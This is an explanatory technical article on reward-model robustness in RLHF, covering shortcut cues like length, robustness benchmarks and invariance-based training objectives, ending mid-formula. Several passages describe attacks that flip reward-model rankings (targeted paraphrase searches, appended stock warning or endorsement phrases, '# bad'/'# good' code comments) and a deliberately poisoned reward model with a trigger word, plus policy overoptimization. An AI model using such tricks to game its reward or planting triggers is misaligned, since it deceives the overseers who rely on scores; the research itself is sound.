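# Do invariance-based training objectives make reward models more robust?

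## What is a reward model, and how does deployment differ from its training data?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in the later stages of building a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model called the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score, but the policy itself doesn't change. In both cases the reward model replaces human judges, who cannot read that many responses, so its errors directly affect the output.

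During training, a reward model often learns to reward a cue, such as length or an agreeable tone, that tended to accompany human approval. It then keeps rewarding that cue in later responses where the cue no longer indicates quality. Invariance-based training objectives are a proposed remedy. Roughly, they require a model to work equally well, or in the same way, across several sets of training data, in the hope that it will rely only on cues that hold in all of them. The best known are invariant risk minimization (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Whether these objectives can help a reward model depends a good deal on how the model learns and what responses it scores after training.

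### Learning from comparisons

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how reward models are trained. Labellers see a prompt and usually two responses, and pick the better one. The developer then takes a copy of a language model, replaces its output layer with a linear layer that produces one number, and trains it on the pairs. The training data shows which response the labeller preferred, but not what number the model should produce for either one.

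The bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. Then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ given x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, m. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(m), averaged over the pairs. A margin of zero, equivalent to a coin flip, gives a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −2, a confident mistake, gives 2.13. The slope of the loss is −σ(−m), so misranked pairs affect the model's weights strongly and well-separated pairs barely affect them. If a simple cue already separates most of the pairs, the model learns little more from those pairs.

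The margin has another property, and it limits where shortcuts can hide. Suppose the score splits into a part that depends on the prompt alone and a part that depends on both prompt and response: r(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so

m = [a(x) + b(x, y⁺)] − [a(x) + b(x, y⁻)] = b(x, y⁺) − b(x, y⁻).

The term a(x) drops out of both the loss and its gradient. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, rely on the same fact when they compare scores from models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They drop the term in the model's implicit reward that depends only on the prompt.

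Both responses in a training comparison answer the same prompt, so a reward model cannot learn that questions about cooking get good answers, the way an image classifier can learn that a grassy background means "cow". The reward model's shortcuts must lie in the response itself, such as its length, or in how the response relates to the prompt, such as sycophantic agreement with something the user said. The prompt can still affect whether a response cue predicts preference, as when longer answers win on essay questions and lose on trivia. But sorting training data by prompt topic will expose a shortcut only if the cue's relationship to preference varies by topic.

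### Spurious features, groups and environments

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the pairs and minimizes the average loss. It is the baseline that every invariance-based objective is meant to beat. ERM uses any cue that lowers the average loss, including spurious features, or shortcuts, which predict the label in training but may not do so in deployment. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) formally splits what a model extracts from a prompt and response into spurious attributes and features that carry the qualities people want. The true reward depends only on the wanted features, but the learned reward may depend on either. The learned reward fails when the spurious attributes no longer go with the preferred response, even though the wanted features are distributed as before. In the paper's example,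 the chosen responses in the training set mostly agree with the user, so the model misranks test pairs in which the better response does not.

A made-up case shows why ERM takes the bait. Let the longer response win in 80% of training pairs, and let the reward model see nothing but length. It lowers its loss most by giving the longer response a margin of about 1.39, at which point σ(m) is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.50, comfortably below the 0.69 of guessing. Now deploy it where the longer response is better only half the time. Accuracy falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.92, worse than guessing, because the model is now confidently wrong on every second pair. (Length is an awkward example in one respect. Longer answers often do contain more, so part of the correlation is legitimate, and a model that ignored length altogether might rank worse.)

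Average accuracy hides this failure, but it shows up when accuracy is measured separately for each group. A group is a subset of the data defined by attributes, often a label combined with a cue. Here the two groups are the examples where the longer answer was preferred and those where the shorter answer was preferred. The length-only model scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its average training accuracy is 80% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

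An environment is a set of training data collected under one condition, such as one source, domain or period. If longer answers won 90% of the comparisons from a web forum and 60% of those from paid labellers, the change is a hint that length was not what people were judging. Forming environments only requires knowing where the data came from, while forming groups requires someone to name the cue in advance and label it. This matters for reward models because, as Ye and colleagues point out, labels for spurious attributes in preference data are often hard to get.

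### What changes at deployment

Deployment shift is any difference between the data a reward model learned from and the data it scores in use. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect more trouble from it in reward modelling than in most classification tasks. Preference datasets are usually small because human judgement is expensive, and small datasets are easy to overfit. The model must also judge a very wide range of machine-written text. At least four things can change, and they call for different remedies.

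In deployment, a reward model may score responses to prompts unlike those in its training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect by training the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy began with an average score of 54.1 across nine tasks. Reasonably good reward models raised it to roughly 60.3, the score that direct preference optimization (DPO) had reached with the same preference data. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had seen only prompts from a different collection than the one used for PPO. It dropped even more when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, and some reward models with top benchmark scores then often failed to improve the policy at all. This larger drop is hard to classify as an effect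 of new prompts, or of any change in the data, and reweighting the preference pairs would not obviously fix it.

In deployment, prompts and answers can be written differently from those in the training data, even when the question and the quality of the answers stay the same. Users make typos, paste in text from speech recognition, or write in another language, and policies start to format their answers in new ways.

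Raters and standards can also change. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) notes that some annotators value detailed explanations, some favour strict refusals, and others prefer a helpful redirection. A company that revises its safety policy may want the opposite label on the same pair of responses. When only the prompts or wording change, the correct ranking stays the same, but here the ranking itself changes. Training a reward model to ignore style will not teach it the new standard, so it needs new labels.

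Finally, the responses can come from a policy trained on the reward model's own scores. During training, the policy samples many responses and the high-scoring ones become more likely, so any cue that the reward model overvalues becomes more common in the text it later scores. This shift depends on the reward model's own mistakes, which makes it hard to represent in any dataset collected beforehand. If training continues long enough, it leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

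### How much accuracy does rewording cost?

New wording is the easiest of these changes to test, because a researcher can edit the text and keep the label. Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in four sections: easy chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). Each prompt has one verified better response and one worse one, and a model scores a point when it ranks the better one higher. The best reward models had scored 95% or more. Wu and colleagues applied 28 edits that should leave the ranking unchanged, then tested ten of the leaderboard's top models on the edited text. Some edits follow fixed templates, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, and a third set targets code, mathematics or safety. Nearly all of them treat both responses the same way, so any loss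 of style affects both.

The accuracies below are for two of the ten, both strong before editing.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Answer formats of maths solutions swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
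| "# bad" added to good code, "# good" to bad code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

These losses do not all have the same cause. Look-alike characters are strange input, and a model can misjudge them without having learned any shortcut. Swapping answer formats comes much closer to a clean test for shortcuts. In RewardBench, every correct maths solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues suspected that reward models had learned to favour the box, so they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. One model lost 22 points and the other lost none, which suggests that the shortcut comes from particular training choices and could be avoided. Paraphrasing falls between these two tests, because a language model did it with only small-scale manual checks that the meaning survived. Some of the measured loss may come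 from paraphrases that blurred a real difference between the two responses.

Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate before editing was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues chose their edits without looking at any particular model, whereas *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for edits that reverse a given model's ranking. The study calls a reward model unstable on a pair of responses if it ranks the pair correctly but some meaning-preserving edit reverses the ranking. The search method computes which words the score is most sensitive to, picks five positions in each response, and uses GPT-4o to reword the text there without changing its meaning. It repeats this up to fifteen times, stopping when the preference flips. A cruder attack appends a stock warning ("this response may be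 harmful or misleading") to the better response and a stock endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases.

The study covered four reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the ranking that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. Before any editing, the Skywork model correctly ranked 61.9% of 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's human preference data. Paraphrase reversed 41.0% of those correct rankings, and the stock phrases reversed 36.0%. For the other three models, paraphrase reversed between 30.7% and 53.2%. Other researchers had deliberately poisoned one of the four models, and a single trigger word reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings. That result is evidence about sabotage more than about ordinary shortcuts.

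These percentages are shares of the pairs that the model ranked correctly at the start, and they count a pair as lost if any attempt reversed the ranking. For the Skywork model, 41.0% is 586 pairs, about a quarter of the full set, which leaves about 37% of all pairs ranked correctly both before and after the attempts. These are worst-case figures, whereas the paraphrase figures from reWordBench are closer to an average. The stock phrases are also weaker evidence than the paraphrases, because a person might reasonably mark down an answer that ends by warning readers against itself. On a second dataset, built from the question set TruthfulQA, the reversal rates are higher (63.1% for paraphrase with the same model), but the model ranked only 28.4% of those pairs correctly at the start. An automatic similarity score decided which answers in that dataset counted as wrong, so the labels may be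 unreliable.

Still, the worst case is relevant to RLHF because training a policy is also a kind of search. The search is for high scores rather than reversed rankings, but it involves far more than fifteen attempts.

### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench has become a less useful guide to how reward models perform in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 harder items, about 70% of them built on unpublished prompts from real users. They cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than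 on the original. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They predicted PPO performance only roughly and were useful mainly for identifying weak reward models.

Unlike the other two benchmarks, RM-Bench isolates shortcuts. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write most of the correct and incorrect responses, so that a reward model couldn't score well just by favoring text from a stronger model. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "easy" comparisons, the correct response is longer or has more formatting. In the "normal" ones, the styles match. In the "hard" ones, the incorrect response is longer or has more formatting.

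A model that reads the content and one that counts headings both get easy comparisons right, so easy accuracy does not distinguish them. They disagree only on hard comparisons, where the style cue favours the wrong response, so hard accuracy is close to a worst-group accuracy for style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on average in October 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, the last of which is below chance. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Liu and colleagues also found that policies were less biased towards style when their reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat, but they compared only four reward models, so the evidence is weak.

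Hard accuracy needs to be read alongside easy accuracy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy of the twenty models that Liu and colleagues listed, 69.4%, but only 57.5% on easy comparisons. A model unaffected by style would score about the same on both. SOLAR seems to have the opposite bias, towards plain and short answers, which is also a shortcut.

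## What do IRM, V-REx and group DRO ask a model to do?

IRM, V-REx and group DRO all compute the loss separately in each environment or group. R_e(r) denotes the average Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(m), of a reward model r on the pairs from environment e. These objectives use the separate losses, or their slopes, to penalize a model that behaves differently across environments or does badly in one of them, whereas ERM uses only the pooled average.

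Most papers state these objectives for classifiers. They carry over easily to reward models because training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The difference between the two responses' rewards replaces the classifier's output, and the correct answer is always that the preferred response has the higher reward.

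### A small example with two cues

Suppose a reward model can detect two things about a pair of responses: which is better and which is longer. Labellers prefer the better response in 75% of pairs, in training and in deployment alike. They prefer the longer response in 90% of pairs in one training environment and in 80% of pairs in another, but in only 10% of pairs in deployment. The two training environments are the same size, and the two cues err independently. (The numbers copy Colored MNIST, an image test in which colour plays the part of length.)

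A model that uses only quality does best with a margin of ln 3, about 1.10, in favour of the better response. A model that uses only length, fitted to the pooled rate of 85%, has a margin of about 1.73 in favour of the longer one. Their losses are:

| Model | 90% environment | 80% environment | Training average | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Length only | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 1.724 |

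ERM selects length because its training loss is lower (0.423 versus 0.562 for quality), and accuracy in deployment is then 10% instead of 75%. Letting the model use both cues doesn't help. ERM would give quality a weight of 1.10 and length a weight of 1.73, so length would still determine the model's choice in every pair on which the cues disagree.

### IRM: one output layer that is best everywhere

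IRM treats the model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the prompt and response into features, and a head w turns the features into a score. In a reward model, Φ is the body of the language model and w is the linear layer on top. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features on which a single head is the best possible head in every environment at once. This gives a problem with two levels:

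minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, for every environment e, w minimizes R_e(w′∘Φ) over all heads w′.

Features that contain only length violate the condition because the best margin for the longer response is ln 9 (2.20) in the 90% environment and ln 4 (1.39) in the 80% environment, and no single head can produce both. Features that contain only quality satisfy it, since the best margin is 1.10 in both environments. Features that contain no information also satisfy it. Tang and Liu (2024) point out in *CRIC*, a paper on measuring invariance, that a constant representation is perfectly invariant but of little use for prediction. Here it would give every pair a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693, so IRM's outer level, which minimizes total loss, selects the quality features instead.

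With this loss and an unrestricted head, the condition requires a given difference in features to predict the same chance of winning in every environment. This is demanding for preference data. If one pool of labellers is more careless than another, the better response might win 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. The best margins for quality are then 1.39 and 0.85, so quality fails the condition too. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the amount of noise to differ between environments, but their argument concerns the average value of the target. Added noise doesn't change that average in ordinary regression, whereas careless labelling does change it when the target is a choice between two responses.

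Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean finding the best head for each environment every time Φ changes. IRMv1 replaces the condition with a penalty. An obvious candidate is the distance between the current head and each environment's best head, but in a simple regression Arjovsky and colleagues found that this distance jumps abruptly at the very solution they wanted. They used the slope of the loss with respect to the head instead, which is zero when the head is already optimal and changes smoothly nearby. There was one more loophole to close. A model can shrink its features and enlarge its head by the same factor, which leaves its predictions unchanged but makes the slope as small as one likes. They therefore fixed the head at the number 1, and proved that for linear models this is enough to detect whether a predictor is invariant. The result is

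minimize Σ_e [ R_e(r) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·r) in w, at w = 1)² ].

Here w simply multiplies every score by a common factor, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For the Bradley–Terry loss, multiplying the scores by w multiplies every margin by w. The slope of −log σ(w·m) at w = 1 is −m·σ(−m), so the penalty for environment e is

( average over e of m·σ(−m) )².

Correctly ranked pairs contribute positive terms to this average and misranked pairs contribute negative ones. The terms cancel when the scale of the margins is optimal for that environment. With the length-only model, the average is +0.087 in the 90% environment, where larger margins would lower the loss, and −0.087 in the 80% environment, where smaller margins would. The square of each is about 0.0075. For the quality-only model, both averages are zero. With both models held fixed, the quality-only model has the lower IRMv1 objective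 once λ exceeds about 18.6.

IRMv1 therefore checks much less than IRM requires. It tests only whether rescaling all the scores would lower the loss in some environment, and a nonlinear model can pass that test without being invariant. Squaring a noisy estimate of the slope overstates the squared slope on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the slope on two separate batches from the same environment and multiply the two estimates.

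*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the fixed head. Each environment gets its own head, and the model scores every example with the average of all the heads. Training updates one head at a time to lower the loss in its own environment, holding the others constant. At equilibrium, no head can lower that loss any further. Because each head can compensate for the rest, the average must then be optimal in every environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, for a broad class of nonlinear heads as well as linear ones. A reward model would need one output layer per data source during training, which would add little compute compared with the language model underneath.

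### V-REx: similar losses in every environment

V-REx ignores the head and compares the losses themselves. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), the objective is the sum of the environment losses plus β times their variance. Many later papers use the average instead of the sum:

minimize (average of R_e over environments) + β · (variance of R_e over environments).

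At β = 0, V-REx is the same as ERM, at least when the environments are the same size. As β grows, V-REx puts more weight on making losses equal across environments, relative to making them low.

The example shows why equal losses are desirable. Because the length-only model's margin is fixed at 1.73, its loss depends only on how often the shorter response is preferred, and rises by 0.173 for every ten percentage points. That rate is 10% and 20% in the two training environments but 90% in deployment, where the loss is 1.724. The quality-only model's loss is the same at every rate. A difference in loss between two fairly similar environments is thus a warning of a much larger loss in an environment that differs further in the same direction, which explains the "extrapolation" in V-REx's name.

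The paper derives V-REx from minimax REx, which makes the extrapolation explicit. Minimax REx minimizes the largest weighted sum of environment losses, where the weights add up to one but may be negative. A weight of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment reproduces deployment exactly, so 8 × 0.509 − 7 × 0.336 gives the length-only model's deployment loss of 1.724, apart from rounding. Much less extrapolation is enough to reject this model, because its loss exceeds the quality model's once the longer response wins fewer than about 77% of pairs. The paper still recommends the variance penalty as simpler, more stable and more effective.

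The variance of the length-only losses is 0.0075, and the quality-only model's average loss is 0.140 higher, so V-REx favors the quality-only model only when β exceeds 0.140 / 0.0075, or about 18.6. If the objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, the threshold is about 37, so penalty weights from different papers aren't comparable without checking the formula. The averaged threshold matches IRMv1's only by coincidence in this simple setting, and the two differ if the length-only model can also adjust its margin. Shrinking the margin brings the two length-only losses closer together, so a less confident version of the shortcut has the lower V-REx objective until β reaches about 45. IRMv1 penalizes a badly scaled margin, and its threshold rises only to about 19.5.

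When a reward model can use both cues, V-REx gradually reduces the model's weight on length as β rises. The weight reaches zero only in the limit of infinite β.

Nothing in the variance penalty distinguishes improving the worse environment from spoiling the better one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran into this when they considered V-REx for training policies. With two environments, the gradient of the variance is proportional to

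(R₁ − R₂) · (∇R₁ − ∇R₂).

If R₁ is the lower loss, the penalty pushes it up and pushes R₂ down. Under the full objective, training raises the lower loss when the gap between the two losses is greater than 1/β. In the length example, the gap is 0.173, so this happens for any β above about 5.8.

Raising the lower loss is the right result there, because the low loss in the 90% environment came from the shortcut. But it would be harmful if one source's loss were lower only because it had clearer comparisons or more careful labellers. V-REx penalises the gap whether it comes from a shortcut or a difference in difficulty, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the penalty can force equally bad predictions everywhere when some examples are noisier than others. Wang and colleagues choose a trusted context, such as multiple-choice questions with checkable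 answers, and pull the other contexts' losses towards its loss without letting the penalty affect the trusted one. A reward-model developer could do something similar with a source of expert labels, but would need to know which source to trust.

### Group DRO: a good worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) doesn't require losses to be equal, or one head to be optimal everywhere. It names a set 𝒬 of data distributions that deployment might resemble and minimizes the loss on the worst of them:

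minimize over r: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ −log σ(m) ].

In the group version, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 𝒬 contains every possible mixture of some chosen groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the problem reduces to

minimize over r: max over groups g of R_g(r).

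The maximum is awkward to train on directly, since finding it would require the loss of every group at every step. Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight q_g for each group instead:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw a group g and a training pair from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that pair.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
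4. Update the model on that pair, with a step proportional to q_g, and go back to step 2.

Group DRO raises the weight of groups with high losses, which gives them more influence on the model. Suppose the groups are "longer preferred" and "shorter preferred", and the model uses only length. Its loss is 0.163 on the first group and 1.897 on the second. With η = 0.1, one draw from each group moves the weights from 50–50 to about 46–54, even though the second group makes up only 15% of the data. Earlier algorithms switched to whichever group currently appeared to have the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training.

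*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process as a game in which one player picks the model and the other picks the group weights. With m groups and convex losses, the best known methods need on the order of m·log(m)/ε² samples to get within ε of the optimum, so crossing several attributes to make finer groups increases the number of samples needed. Neural network losses aren't convex, so this is only a rough guide for a reward model.

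In the example, group DRO picks length, as ERM does, because the worst loss across the two training environments is 0.509 for length and 0.562 for quality. Group DRO could lower the worst loss further, to 0.500, by refitting the length-only model to the 80% environment, with a margin of 1.39.

Suppose we apply group DRO to the groups "longer preferred" and "shorter preferred". A model using only quality still has a loss of 0.562 in both groups, but a model using only length has a loss of 1.897 when the shorter response won. Group DRO therefore favors quality, with no penalty weight to tune. If the model can use both cues, the best solution gives length a weight of exactly zero.

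The pairs and the objective are the same in both cases, and only the grouping has changed. Mixtures of the two environments contain between 80% and 90% of pairs in which the longer response won. Deployment, at 10%, is far outside that range. Mixtures of the two preference groups can have any proportion from 0% to 100%, so deployment is one of them. The grouping even matters more than the objective here: V-REx applied to the preference groups picks quality with β at zero, because averaging the two groups equally already makes length useless. (Classifiers need a group for every combination of label and cue, which would make four. In preference data, swapping the order of the two responses turns one combination into another, so two groups are enough.)

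A model with a good worst case can thus also be invariant, but only if the groups are right. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which a target Y equals its cause X₁ plus some noise, and X₂ equals Y plus a little more noise. When the variance of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best regression gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both, and later changes to X₂ would not affect it. DRO over the two environments won't find this regression. Under standard smoothness conditions, a solution to the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses, and the regression that minimizes any such average relies mainly on X₂. Ahuja and colleagues describe the same limitation in terms of deployment, noting that DRO over training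 sources assumes the test data is a mixture of those sources.

Protecting against every mixture also lowers accuracy when the mixture doesn't change. On data like the training set, the quality-only model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and the length-only model 85%. A developer who chooses the quality-only model gives up those ten points to avoid losing 65 in deployment, which is worthwhile only if the shift is likely.

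These objectives have little effect once the training loss is near zero. If a large model fits every training pair with a wide margin, its loss is near zero in every group. Group DRO then has almost no worst-group loss to reduce, and the V-REx variance and the IRMv1 penalty both approach zero, the latter because m·σ(−m) approaches zero for large margins m. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine group DRO with strong regularization, either a heavy penalty on large weights or early stopping. They also suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, because small groups are easier to memorize.

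### DRO over a ball of distributions

Choosing groups requires some idea of what might change. An older form of DRO needs only a distance. It lets 𝒬 contain every distribution within a radius ρ of the training data P:

𝒬 = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }.

If D is a divergence such as KL divergence, Q can differ from the training data only in how often each pair occurs. The worst case gives more weight to pairs with higher losses, whatever the reason the losses are high. If D is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another, Q can also contain slightly altered examples. This fits typos and paraphrases better than it fits a change in how often longer responses win.

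Sagawa and colleagues object that a large ball makes a model prepare for implausible worst cases, and this happens in the length example. The shorter response wins 15% of pairs in the pooled training data and 90% in deployment, which puts deployment at a relative entropy of 1.40 from the training data. A distribution made up entirely of pairs in which labellers preferred the worse response is only 1.39 away. Any relative-entropy ball large enough to include deployment therefore also includes this distribution, in which quality is always misleading. Over such a ball, a reward model that gives every response the same score has a better worst case than either the quality-only or the length-only model.

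### Matching representations

Another family of methods, representation matching, trains a model to produce features with the same distribution under different conditions. IRM and V-REx instead train it to keep the relationship between the features and the label stable. Either kind of invariance can hold without the other.

Domain-adversarial training does this with a second network that tries to distinguish the domains. Wu and Choudhury (2025) adapted the idea to reward models in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain, such as Korean. The language model has two heads. One produces the reward, and the other, called the critic, produces a number d for each prompt and response. The critic learns to make the gap

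W = E_source[d] − E_target[d]

as large as possible, with a penalty that stops d from changing too steeply. At its largest, the gap approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings. The language model is then updated to shrink the gap while the critic stays fixed, and at the same time to lower the Bradley–Terry loss on the source pairs. Repeating these steps should leave embeddings that still separate good responses from bad ones but no longer reveal the domain.

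Wu and Choudhury back this up with a bound. For a reward model whose output changes by at most K per unit of distance,

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · (Wasserstein distance between source and target).

Error here is a soft measure of how often the reward model disagrees with the true reward. The bound assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, which is reasonable for a translation of the same question and answer but not when the standards change.

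Matching can fail to remove a shortcut based on length. Every pair in the example has a longer and a shorter response, and the range of lengths may be the same in deployment as in training. People's preference between the two has changed, but unlabelled responses don't show this. The critic would therefore have no difference to detect, and the reward model would keep its shortcut. Matching can also remove useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it enforces the wrong invariance when the true distribution of labels or causes differs between domains. If a newer policy writes good responses much more often than the old one did, an embedding that hides the difference between the two policies may also have to hide some of the difference in quality.

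Kernel penalties do the matching without a second network. The usual one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a similarity function k, called a kernel, it compares samples u, u′ from one group with samples v, v′ from another:

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2·E[k(u, v)].

The penalty is small when samples are about as similar across the groups as within them. With the kernel k(u, v) = u·v, it equals the squared distance between the group averages. Other kernels, such as the Gaussian, compare the whole distributions. A developer can compute the penalty on features, scores or margins and add it to the ordinary loss.

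The groups can also be defined by something other than domain. If they are "longer preferred" and "shorter preferred" pairs, comparing their margins directly penalizes reliance on length. The length-only model has average margins of +1.73 and −1.73, so the squared difference is about 12. The quality-only model has identical margin distributions in the two groups, so its penalty is zero. A penalty weight of only 0.012 is enough to give the quality-only model the lower total loss. The penalty brings the model closer to counterfactual invariance, the property that a score wouldn't change if only the length changed, but doesn't guarantee it. Two groups can have matching margin distributions even if padding an individual response would still change its score.

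### What the developer has to supply

The methods differ most in the information they need during training, and it is this information that decides the outcome of the example:

| Method | Needed beyond labelled pairs | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | Length |
| IRMv1 | Environment labels | Quality, if λ is above about 18.6 |
| V-REx (average form) | Environment labels | Quality, if β is above about 18.6 |
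| Group DRO over environments | Environment labels | Length |
| Group DRO over preference groups | The cue, labelled on every pair | Quality |
| DRO over a relative-entropy ball | A radius | Neither, if the ball covers deployment |
| Domain-adversarial training | Unlabelled deployment data | Length, if responses look the same in deployment |
| MMD between preference groups | The cue, labelled on every pair | Quality, if the weight is above about 0.012 |

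(The thresholds for IRMv1, V-REx and MMD compare the two models with their margins fixed.)

Only training requires these labels. A reward model trained with group DRO, for example, can score a new response without a group label.

With environment labels, the developer doesn't have to name the shortcut. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) add in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a study of IRM on text, that IRM doesn't assume the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, as some other methods do. But the environments must differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label. If the longer response had won 85% of pairs in both training environments, the length-only model would have had equal losses and an optimal margin in each, and V-REx and IRMv1 would have selected it at any penalty weight. Splitting one dataset at random produces environments with the same problem. Arjovsky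 and colleagues note that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can be worse, because it may introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relationship that IRM is meant to find.

Attribute labels avoid the dependence on luck, but some cues are harder to label than others. For length, a program can count the words in both responses and assign each pair to a group. For flattery or a confident tone, a human or another model would have to judge each response, and that judge may have its own biases.

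## When do these objectives fail in theory?

The length example favored invariance-based objectives because it had one shortcut, two environments that exposed it, and unlimited data. With more shortcuts, fewer environments or a larger model, IRM, V-REx and group DRO can produce the same model as ERM, and sometimes a worse one. The proofs are for classifiers and regressions, but those for the logistic loss apply directly to preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss is the logistic loss applied to the margin.

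### Too few environments, or environments too alike

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their setting, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features, all Gaussian with mean y·μ. The invariant features have the same μ and variance in every environment, while both can change between environments for the d_e environmental features. The learner gets infinite data from E environments and sees a scrambled version of the features, from which it could in principle recover the originals. For preference data, y would record which of two responses the labeller preferred, and the features would be differences between the responses, such as in length.

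When the scrambling is linear and E is larger than d_e, any useful predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. But if E is d_e or less and the environments' means are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses them, because some predictor that uses them satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

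This happens because shortcuts can cancel out each other's changes. Suppose length and flattery are both shortcuts, each with a variance of 1. In environment A, the preferred response leads by 1 unit of length and 0.5 units of flattery on average. In environment B, it leads by 0.5 units of length and 1 unit of flattery. The best weight on a single cue is twice its mean divided by its variance. For length, that is 2 in A and 1 in B, so IRM rejects it. IRM rejects flattery for the same reason. But the sum of the two has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 1.5 in both, and IRM accepts it. V-REx accepts it too, since its loss is the same in A and B. The sum picks the preferred response 86% of the time, compared with 75% for quality in the length example. If both leads change sign in deployment, this falls to 14%.

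A third environment in which both leads equal 1 would rule out the sum, because the sum's best weight there is 2. No other mixture of length and flattery passes in all three environments. A mixture of shortcuts has d_e weights, and each environment adds one equation that those weights must satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement is milder than Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier one, which grows with the dimension of the whole input when that dimension is large.

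For nonlinear models, counting environments doesn't help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and isn't. In the space of environmental features, draw balls around the typical values for each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of its data. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, as ERM would. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

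exp( −d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 ),

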